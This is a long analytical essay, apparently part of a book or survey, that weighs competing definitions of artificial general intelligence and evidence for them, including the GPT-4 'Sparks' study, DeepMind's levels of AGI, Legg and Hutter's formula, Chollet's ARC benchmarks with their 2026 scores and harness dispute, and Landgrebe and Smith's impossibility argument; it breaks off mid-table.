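1. Healthy scepticism about metrics. They concede a good deal here. A person who passes a law exam can usually do related work that the exam left out, whereas developers may have tuned a model to the exact types of question. Readers also tend to assume that fluent text comes from an intelligent writer.
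2. Ideological commitment to other theories, such as the view that intelligence requires explicit symbols and logic. They reply that if a system passes a well-constructed test, the way it works is beside the point.
3. Devotion to human or biological exceptionalism. Under this heading they put the demand that an AGI be conscious, which nobody knows how to measure.
4. Concern about the economic implications, which they think leads people to confuse what AGI should be with what it is.

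Only the first of these reasons is mainly about evidence. The others explain why critics might want to deny that AGI exists, but someone who fears for her job can still be right that a model can't multiply. The list also omits the most ordinary reason for reluctance, that the models got too many things wrong.

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He advises readers to "read plainly" and emphasize the word "general". Developers trained each earlier landmark system, from the Mark I Perceptron to AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, for a particular purpose, and it did nothing else, however spectacular its results. Language models broke this pattern, so Sloan dates AGI to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. He imagines handing the GPT-3 researchers a laptop connected to the models of 2026, and has no doubt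 they would call what they saw AGI.

Language models do differ from AlphaGo, but this shows only that they aren't narrow in the way AlphaGo was. Calling them AGI on that basis assumes that any system that isn't narrow is AGI. Sloan himself sees a remaining difference between the "immediate" generality of the big models and the "eventual" generality of a diligent human, who can solve an unfamiliar puzzle in minutes while a model is still working on it. He then suggests, half-jokingly, that having to distinguish kinds of generality is a sign that AGI has arrived. But Voss, Pennachin and Goertzel were already making such distinctions in the 2000s, when no such system existed.

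### What Microsoft's researchers asked GPT-4 to do

Neither essay reported new tests. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had published a 155-page hands-on study, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in March 2023. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and the researchers had begun experimenting with an early version of GPT-4 in 2022.

The Microsoft researchers mostly made up tasks for GPT-4 and examined its answers. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes several of these tasks. One was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top, keyboard up, to make a flat platform for the next layer. The researchers also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes,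 a program to judge a patient's risk of diabetes, and a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron for US president.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked for a unicorn again, and GPT-4 put the horn back. This is harder to explain as copying than the rhyming proof is, because textbooks are full of proofs about primes and probably only the rhyme was new.

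Bubeck and colleagues, as quoted in Schreiner's *Artificial General Intelligence*, claimed that GPT-4 could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. They judged its performance in all these fields "strikingly close to human-level". They conceded that it hallucinated, had trouble with some mathematics, and was intelligent in a way that was "decidedly not human-like". They also denied that it came close to doing everything a person can do, or that it had its own motives and goals. Schreiner questioned how much of the claim remained, and settled on the modest reading that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models.

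Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that companies were using the research paper format for PR pitches. He pointed out that the introduction to Microsoft's GPT-4 paper described its approach as subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because the public version of GPT-4 was different and, according to Microsoft, less powerful.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the secrecy about training data was worse, because without knowing what was in the data, nobody could tell whether GPT-4 had solved a problem or remembered the answer. His colleague Ernie Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, added that OpenAI had begun to feed users' experiments back into the training data, so even a new question might soon end up there. Marcus also found the phrase "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI too vague to test, and asked whether a calculator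 would qualify.

How much these complaints matter depends on what the researchers were trying to show. If generality is only the ability to do many kinds of task at all, one genuine success at each kind is enough, and choosing impressive cases by hand is a less serious fault. Contamination would still be serious, since recalling an answer isn't doing the task. But Bubeck and colleagues also made a claim about how well the model performs, and a collection of successes can't support that without a count of the failures.

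*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the conclusion. It tested GPT-4 on 21 simple reasoning problems from a wide range of areas and concluded that the model can't reason. Most of the problems were new, and the rest were familiar puzzles, altered so that the model would be less likely to recognise them. Like the study that included the unicorn drawing, this one was qualitative. Their findings don't contradict each other, because a model can do many hard tasks and still fail at many easy ones. Neither study drew its tasks from an agreed list that would let anyone calculate a success rate.

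### Grading breadth and level separately

A group at Google DeepMind tried to impose some order on this. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort systems by two things at once. One is performance, which they grade against people who have the relevant skill, so that they would compare a system's English prose only with that of literate, fluent speakers. The other is generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. Their examples date from September 2023 or soon after:

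| Performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
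| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The grid includes a category for systems that are general but weak, which the contrast between narrow AI and AGI lacks. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT in this category, which they call "Emerging AGI".

Later papers disagree about this placement. Bakshi reports it correctly, but Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that Morris and colleagues classed current systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI. The confusion probably comes from another entry in Morris and colleagues' grid, where they also list the best language models as competent narrow AI "for a subset of tasks", such as short essays and simple coding. But their text explicitly classes models like ChatGPT as Level 1 general AI overall, because they were competent at some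 tasks but only emerging at most tasks.

Morris and colleagues reply directly to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. They agree that generality is crucial, but say that it must be paired with a measure of performance, since a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct isn't yet good enough. They also place the essay's definition of AGI at the emerging level, and say that the competent level best fits many of the older definitions. So the two sides could agree on every fact about ChatGPT and still disagree over whether an emerging AGI counts as an AGI.

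*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, reserves the plain term "AGI" for the competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". This sounds like the opposite of the 2023 complaint that the models were general but did not perform well enough. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, is an author of both papers.

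The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A system's breadth therefore can't be measured until someone picks that level. For example, a system might beat unskilled people at 950 tasks out of 1,000 and the median skilled adult at 400 of them. If the target is "emerging", the system is very general but weak, whereas if the target is "competent", it is strong on 400 tasks, too few to count as general.

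Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Their grid also has five grades of performance but only two of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection to this by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who in 2025 proposed five levels of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

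In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the DeepMind follow-up, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid giving a system a single grade. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose profiling a system by comparing its score on each with the scores of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In their view, a system that falls below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. They haven't yet produced such a profile for a real system, and they say existing tests have large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

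### Whether breadth without reliability is generality

Marcus and Davis (2023) answered the October essay within weeks in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. They accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of shifting the goalposts, and reported that Legg, when asked, agreed that the pair had lowered the bar. Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" at least comparable to a person's. He and Davis wrote that the models of 2023 didn't meet this definition, especially on reliability. The models couldn't count, multiply five-digit numbers or dependably follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained how to do all three. They also couldn't competently cross-examine a hostile witness or read a full-length book, even though both tasks consist entirely of language.

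Some of their other arguments are weaker. They point out that graphics chips, built for video games, and the web, built for sharing physics papers, both proved useful for much else, yet neither is an AGI. But a chatbot can itself write a contract or translate a letter, however imperfectly, which a graphics chip can't. They also argue that if language models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything, whereas specialists in robotics or planning preferred other methods. By that reasoning people aren't generally intelligent either, since offices use spreadsheets instead of clerks for arithmetic.

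Their examples are also out of date. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that although reasoning models are generally more reliable than others, their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. Many models remained sensitive to superficial rewording of a prompt.

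So the central question in Marcus's reply is still open, and a hypothetical example helps clarify it. System A attempts 1,000 kinds of task and succeeds on 30% of its tries at each. System B does ten kinds perfectly and no others. System C attempts the same 1,000 kinds as System A, does 300 perfectly, and always fails at the other 700.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task it can do at all | 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
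| Kinds it gets right at least 90% of the time | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| Expected successes on one job of each kind | 300 | 10 | 300 |

If breadth means what a system can do at all, A is by far the most general. With a 90% threshold, A has no breadth and ranks below B, which is about as narrow as a system can be. Neither result seems right. A and C tie on average score, yet most people would much rather employ C, because they could learn which 300 jobs to give it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point about real systems, which can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if their reliability is uneven and users can't tell where they will fail.

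How much a 30% success rate limits A depends on whether its failures are random or fall on the same jobs every time. If each attempt is independent and a program can check the answers, A can retry, and ten attempts give it a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That would make A useful for any task whose answers are easy to check automatically. If A fails on the same 70% of jobs every time, retrying doesn't help. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same complex task can give "wildly different results", so some real failures are at least partly random.

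A fixed threshold also ignores differences between tasks. A 30% success rate is excellent for a footballer taking shots but dangerous for a pharmacist filling prescriptions. Morris and colleagues handle this fairly well by grading systems against people skilled at each task, so the standard varies with the task.

By that standard, Marcus was right that the models of 2023 weren't AGI in the sense most people had given the term. But he and Davis didn't show that the models were narrow, and didn't really try to. System A performs poorly, but its problem is plainly different from System B's, and calling both narrow would hide the difference.

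People are also surprisingly tolerant of unreliability in one another. A ten-year-old would do worse than a skilled adult at nearly every job, and probably worse than ChatGPT did in 2023 at many of them, but nobody would call her intelligence narrow. Part of the reason is that she will get better at whatever she takes up, including tasks that are new to her, and a count of the tasks she can do today doesn't measure that ability to learn.

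## Coping with the unfamiliar and the case that chatbots are still narrow

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on how much time each one gets. A person who solves a hard problem immediately may have seen it before, and a person with unlimited time might solve it by trying everything. They take intelligence to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. This suggests a sense of "general" based on transfer, in which a system is general to the extent that it succeeds at things nobody prepared it for.

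If generality means coping with the unfamiliar, a long list of tasks that a chatbot can do is weak evidence of it, because developers may have prepared the system for everything on the list. So someone can accept every example of a chatbot's breadth and still call the chatbot narrow.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter compared ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

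Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if she is right.
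- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

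An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that earns the full reward in one 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere therefore scores about a hundredth as much as an agent that earns a tenth of the reward in one 10-bit environment.

This is why Deep Blue does badly on the measure. It earns nearly the full reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter think a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations would score higher. In a comparison very close to Goertzel's reprogramming test, they also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened.

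No one can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, not a test. The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Other weights might rank the same agents differently. It also isn't clear that people would score well. Legg and Hutter suggest that much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so some learning algorithms might compare well with us.

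### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it is a mistake to measure intelligence against every possible environment, because human intelligence is quite specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but do very badly when asked for the longest. They also handle two-dimensional puzzles far better than four-dimensional ones. Chollet therefore limits the measurement to tasks within human experience.

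He also wants a measure to take account of preparation. If developers can build in unlimited knowledge or provide unlimited practice, they can "buy" any level of skill at a given task without making the system any better at the next one. So Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for three things:

- Priors are what the system knew at the start.
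- Experience is how much practice it had.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from what the system has practised.

Suppose two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They would be evenly matched, but the first learned far more efficiently, so she is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, at least at learning chess.

Chollet grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the situation is. An image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs shows local generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, and in 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached this level. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. He also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the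 system, since a program might solve a puzzle it has never seen by using rules that its programmer wrote for that kind of puzzle.

Both definitions make generality a matter of degree. Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent on a single scale and doesn't mark where general intelligence begins. Chollet says that general intelligence is not a binary property, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but says it is hard to deny that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough reason to test whether systems succeed in unfamiliar situations.

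### The closed-scope argument

Goertzel's 2023 case against calling chatbots general depends on this sense of the word. Written out, it runs:

1. A system is narrow if it has a fixed range of tasks and can't generalise to contexts qualitatively very different from those within the range.
2. A language model's range is a subset of the tasks that material on the internet exemplifies.
3. This range is broader than any one person's, so the model looks general to the people who use it.
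4. The range is nevertheless fixed by what people knew and could do when developers collected the training data.
5. So the model is narrow, although "closed-scope" describes it better.

(One item in Goertzel's list of closed-scope traits describes intelligence that is "*not* tied" to a fixed scope. The "not" must be a slip, because the next item refers to "this closed scope", and the corresponding item in his list for narrow AI doesn't have it.)

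The third step is the most original part of the argument. A lawyer who tries a chatbot on tax, pottery and Portuguese will run out of subjects long before it does, so she never reaches its limits. A closed-scope system would therefore seem general to her. But a system without such limits would seem general to her too, so we can't tell from her experience which kind she is using.

Goertzel cites history as evidence that the edge exists. A hundred years ago, nobody knew how to do many of the things the internet now has examples of, and he expects the internet in fifty years to contain things we can't yet conceive of. People keep adding new kinds of things to it, while a model trained today has only today's version.

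This argument compares one program, frozen at one date, with all of humanity over a century. Most people never invent a new kind of task, and nobody calls them narrow for it. Goertzel also says that individuals adapt far better than language models, which he thinks can handle only relatively minor variations on their training data. That claim is more relevant to comparing a chatbot with a person, but the history of human invention is not evidence for it.

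### The core AGI hypothesis

Goertzel thinks it is wrong to treat generality as a matter of degree, so that a chatbot could be partway there. In 2014 he gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to the view that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is "at bottom qualitatively different" from doing so for systems with narrower scope and weaker generalisation.

The hypothesis is compatible with measuring generality on a continuous scale, because two systems might differ only in degree on Legg and Hutter's scale and still need quite different designs. Altitude is also a matter of degree, but nobody can reach orbit by improving balloons. Goertzel says that most researchers in the community around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, worked under some version of this hypothesis. People who became enthusiastic about AGI after the recent successes of deep learning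 tend to expect that step-by-step improvement will be enough. Goertzel thinks that improving language models step by step won't produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though the models could be an important component of such a system.

The hypothesis would look much weaker if gradually improved language models began to handle unfamiliar situations as well as people do. A defender couldn't easily dismiss this by saying that the models used tools, because Goertzel counts systems with added components as language-model systems as long as the language model does most of the coordinating. He excludes systems in which the language model is neither the main contributor nor the main coordinator, and future models with radically new architectures or learning methods.

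### What would refute the closed-scope argument

The argument is difficult to test because what counts as one of "the tasks that the internet exemplifies" depends on how broadly one defines a task. If "proving theorems" is one task, no proof, however original, could fall outside these tasks. If proving each theorem is a separate task, every new proof falls outside them, but so does multiplying two large numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

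New results in mathematics are an obvious test of whether a model can cope with the unfamiliar, because a proof of something nobody had proved can't have been in its training data. A common objection is that such a proof only recombines known techniques. It may, but so do most proofs by mathematicians, who get full credit for them. To apply the objection only to machines, someone would have to describe a proof that isn't a recombination. If only proofs that found a new branch of mathematics qualify, nearly all mathematicians would fail the test too.

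The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, makes a better reply in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It argues that reasoning models can automate work if the underlying model knows the domain well and there is an exact way to check answers. It cites a novel result in quantum physics, published in late 2025, as an example of such automation. On this view, the models are still bound to task-specific training, but they now learn chains of reasoning as well as answers. The foundation says human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way. Mathematics meets both conditions about as well as any subject could, so we should expect new theorems if this account is right, and they can't do much to refute it.

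A cleaner test would take Goertzel's century literally by training a model only on text from before 1926 and then teaching it to program a computer, using the lessons that a bright person from 1926 would need. If the model learned as fast as that person would, it would clearly have left its original range. There may be too little text from before 1926 to train a good model, though. Another approach is to invent tasks that require almost no knowledge, so that a model gains little from its training on internet text.

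### The ARC puzzles

Chollet took this second approach in 2019, when he published a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 alongside his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as turning every enclosed area yellow, and then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving them requires only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others.

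The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%. Language models without later training in reasoning did badly, and still did in March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first systems built on language models to make real progress.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The winning competition entry that year scored 24%. According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model at the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and a system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

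The foundation doubts that this rise came entirely from better reasoning. It kept the test puzzles private, but they resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or ARC.

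ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. No one explains the rules or the goal. The foundation tried to make the games unlike existing ones and unlike one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

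The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level on their first encounter. A typical person might not solve them all.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. An AI that finished every level with 25% more actions than the human would score 64%. A middling total can therefore come from failing at many games or from finishing all of them with slightly too many actions.

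At launch, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models in its title. Then the scores rose very quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
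| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Some models on the same list did well on ARC-AGI-2 but very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.55% on the second. This fits the suspicion that some models had learned a type of puzzle. It could also mean that exploring an unexplained game requires abilities that solving a grid puzzle doesn't.

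### The dispute over the harness

The table doesn't show that the foundation changed how it tested the models. Its original policy was to use no harness for official scores, because it believed a real AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding". It had good reason to be wary of harnesses, since one that researchers built after seeing a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

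OpenAI objected that the official set-up handicapped its models by discarding their reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% officially but 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet responded that he would not allow harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but would accept general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

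For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the foundation published both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses the developer's own method of compressing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

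| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures most reports quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. Some early coverage also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own reporting on this point and gave the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

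The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter seems at least as reasonable for comparing a model with a person, because the human players could remember why they had made their last move. Keeping a model's reasoning gives the model no information about the games, but it does make the 99.9% a score for the model and harness together. Anyone who calls Astra general because of that score is describing the combination.

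### What the ARC scores say about closed scope

The scores are better evidence against the closed-scope argument than a new theorem would be. The private games need little knowledge, come without instructions and are as unlike anything on the internet as the foundation could make them. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it found that once leading models have worked out how a game functions, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

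When the test came out, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had raised a similar worry, that the whole ARC series might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

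Chollet's definition takes account of everything a system knew and practised beforehand, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken in each game. It leaves out the trillions of tokens a model has read and any practice on similar games that its developers may have given it. It also leaves out the cost of running the system. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

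Goertzel's claim that language models cope only with minor variations on their training data now looks doubtful, unless developers trained the models on many games very similar to those in ARC. The ARC games don't test his broader claim, that people keep inventing kinds of task and a trained model doesn't, because they don't require players to invent a new human activity.

### Fixed parameters and borrowed memory

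Astra learned how each game worked while playing it, but its parameters did not change. This matters if continued learning is essential to general intelligence, as Voss thought in 2002. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, cites a proposal by Steinbauer and colleagues that lists continued learning as one of six pillars of efficient general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's definition allows fixed parameters. In their framework, an agent is a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far, and the rule need never change. They place no limits on how the agent works inside. How much of the past it can use matters, and they show that a simple table-keeping program becomes more intelligent when its table goes back further. If a harness gives a model a longer memory, the two together are a better agent.

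Chollet's framework is less clear about chatbots. He distinguishes between an intelligent system, which updates itself using feedback, and the "skill programs" it produces. A skill program can have a working memory and adapt within its task, but it is a frozen version of the system's abilities. In his example, the process that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, a chatbot would be a skill program, and the intelligence would lie in the training process that produced it.

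The analogy fits Astra less well. The foundation also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat, then one to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. In Chollet's terms, Astra was producing skill programs, which is what he says an intelligent system does.

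So the memory in a harness counts as continued learning, if that means acquiring knowledge and skills from experience while in use. It is less clear how much other learning it can replace. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as where a client keeps her invoices, but less well for skills that people acquire through practice and can't put into words, such as a doctor's ability to spot a faint shadow on an X-ray. A chatbot could save examples of such shadows, but it can read only a limited amount at once, and summarising older material loses detail. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test these limits, because people finish most of its games in a few minutes, whereas a new employee keeps improving for months.

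Parameters also don't have to stay fixed. Test-time training, the technique that did so well in the 2024 ARC competition, adjusts a network's parameters during the test. Closed scope may therefore be a better description of how companies currently run chatbots than of what language models could become.

### The claim that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Goertzel. They have argued since 2022 that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because the mathematics for building one isn't available. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument and answers its critics:

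1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically, so a sample of their past behaviour can't adequately represent their future behaviour.
3. Machine learning has grounds for expecting success only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of such a system.
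5. So no computer will reproduce general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the gamble looks profitable. But a player who starts with £100 and wins exactly half of 100 rounds ends up with about 52p. The average over all possible players is about £13,000, because a few win enormous sums. Someone who knew only the average would badly mispredict the result for nearly every player. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble.

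One objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument appeals to a theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the objection goes, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find this network, and they are clearly right about that. They also point out that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is such a function.

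Another objection is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that the mind is physical, but they call the claim about simulation an unproven conjecture. They argue that simulating a brain would require the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of one brain and wouldn't predict an open environment.

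This last point seems too weak to support the conclusion. Each person is also a single trajectory and can't predict an open environment either, yet Landgrebe and Smith regard people as generally intelligent. A machine would only have to cope as well as one person to be a counterexample to their claim.

The third step has a similar weakness. Good results in training don't guarantee good results on new data that differ from the training data, but a model may still do well on them. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, so it is physically possible. To show that no trained machine could do it too, they need a reason beyond the lack of a guarantee.

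Landgrebe and Smith also answer critics who point to rising benchmark scores. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. Several leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When another group built a harder version with code that wasn't public, leading models scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the original. Landgrebe and Smith say that some of this gap reflects the harder problems, and that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible.

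Landgrebe and Smith predict that if testers keep renewing their material and hold it out of training, machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. ARC-AGI-3's private games meet part of this condition, and the leading models now solve nearly all of them. Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss these results. They could answer that games with fixed rules are the sort of regular system that mathematics can model, and the ARC Prize Foundation's account of the games would support them.

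## Human-level ability and the 2026 argument in Nature

Landgrebe and Smith think no machine could have general intelligence, but even they agree that people have it. Someone arguing that machines can have it could therefore start from people and ask what a machine would have to do to count as generally intelligent too. Chen, Belkin and colleagues do this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, and conclude that current language models already qualify. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen works in both linguistics and computer science. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but they relied mostly on the range of tasks the models would attempt, while Chen and colleagues put more weight on how well the models do them.

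Their argument has five steps:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. We attribute it to other people because of how they behave, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

The argument starts from the point that no individual knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so general intelligence can't require either. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a mostly sympathetic commentary, quotes the essay's summary of this point: "A definition that excludes essentially all humans is not a definition of general intelligence." Erika Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California, reports that its authors also don't require a system to think the way people do or to surpass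 them. They set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence as too remote from most discussion of AI.

They require "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth means abilities across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases. A person has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it does arithmetic better than any person. This is a sensible way to handle a vague word, but it is least useful for something that resembles a person in some respects and a calculator in others.

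### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues don't propose a single test. They describe three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, which Johnson summarises:

| Tier | What it takes | Do they say current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
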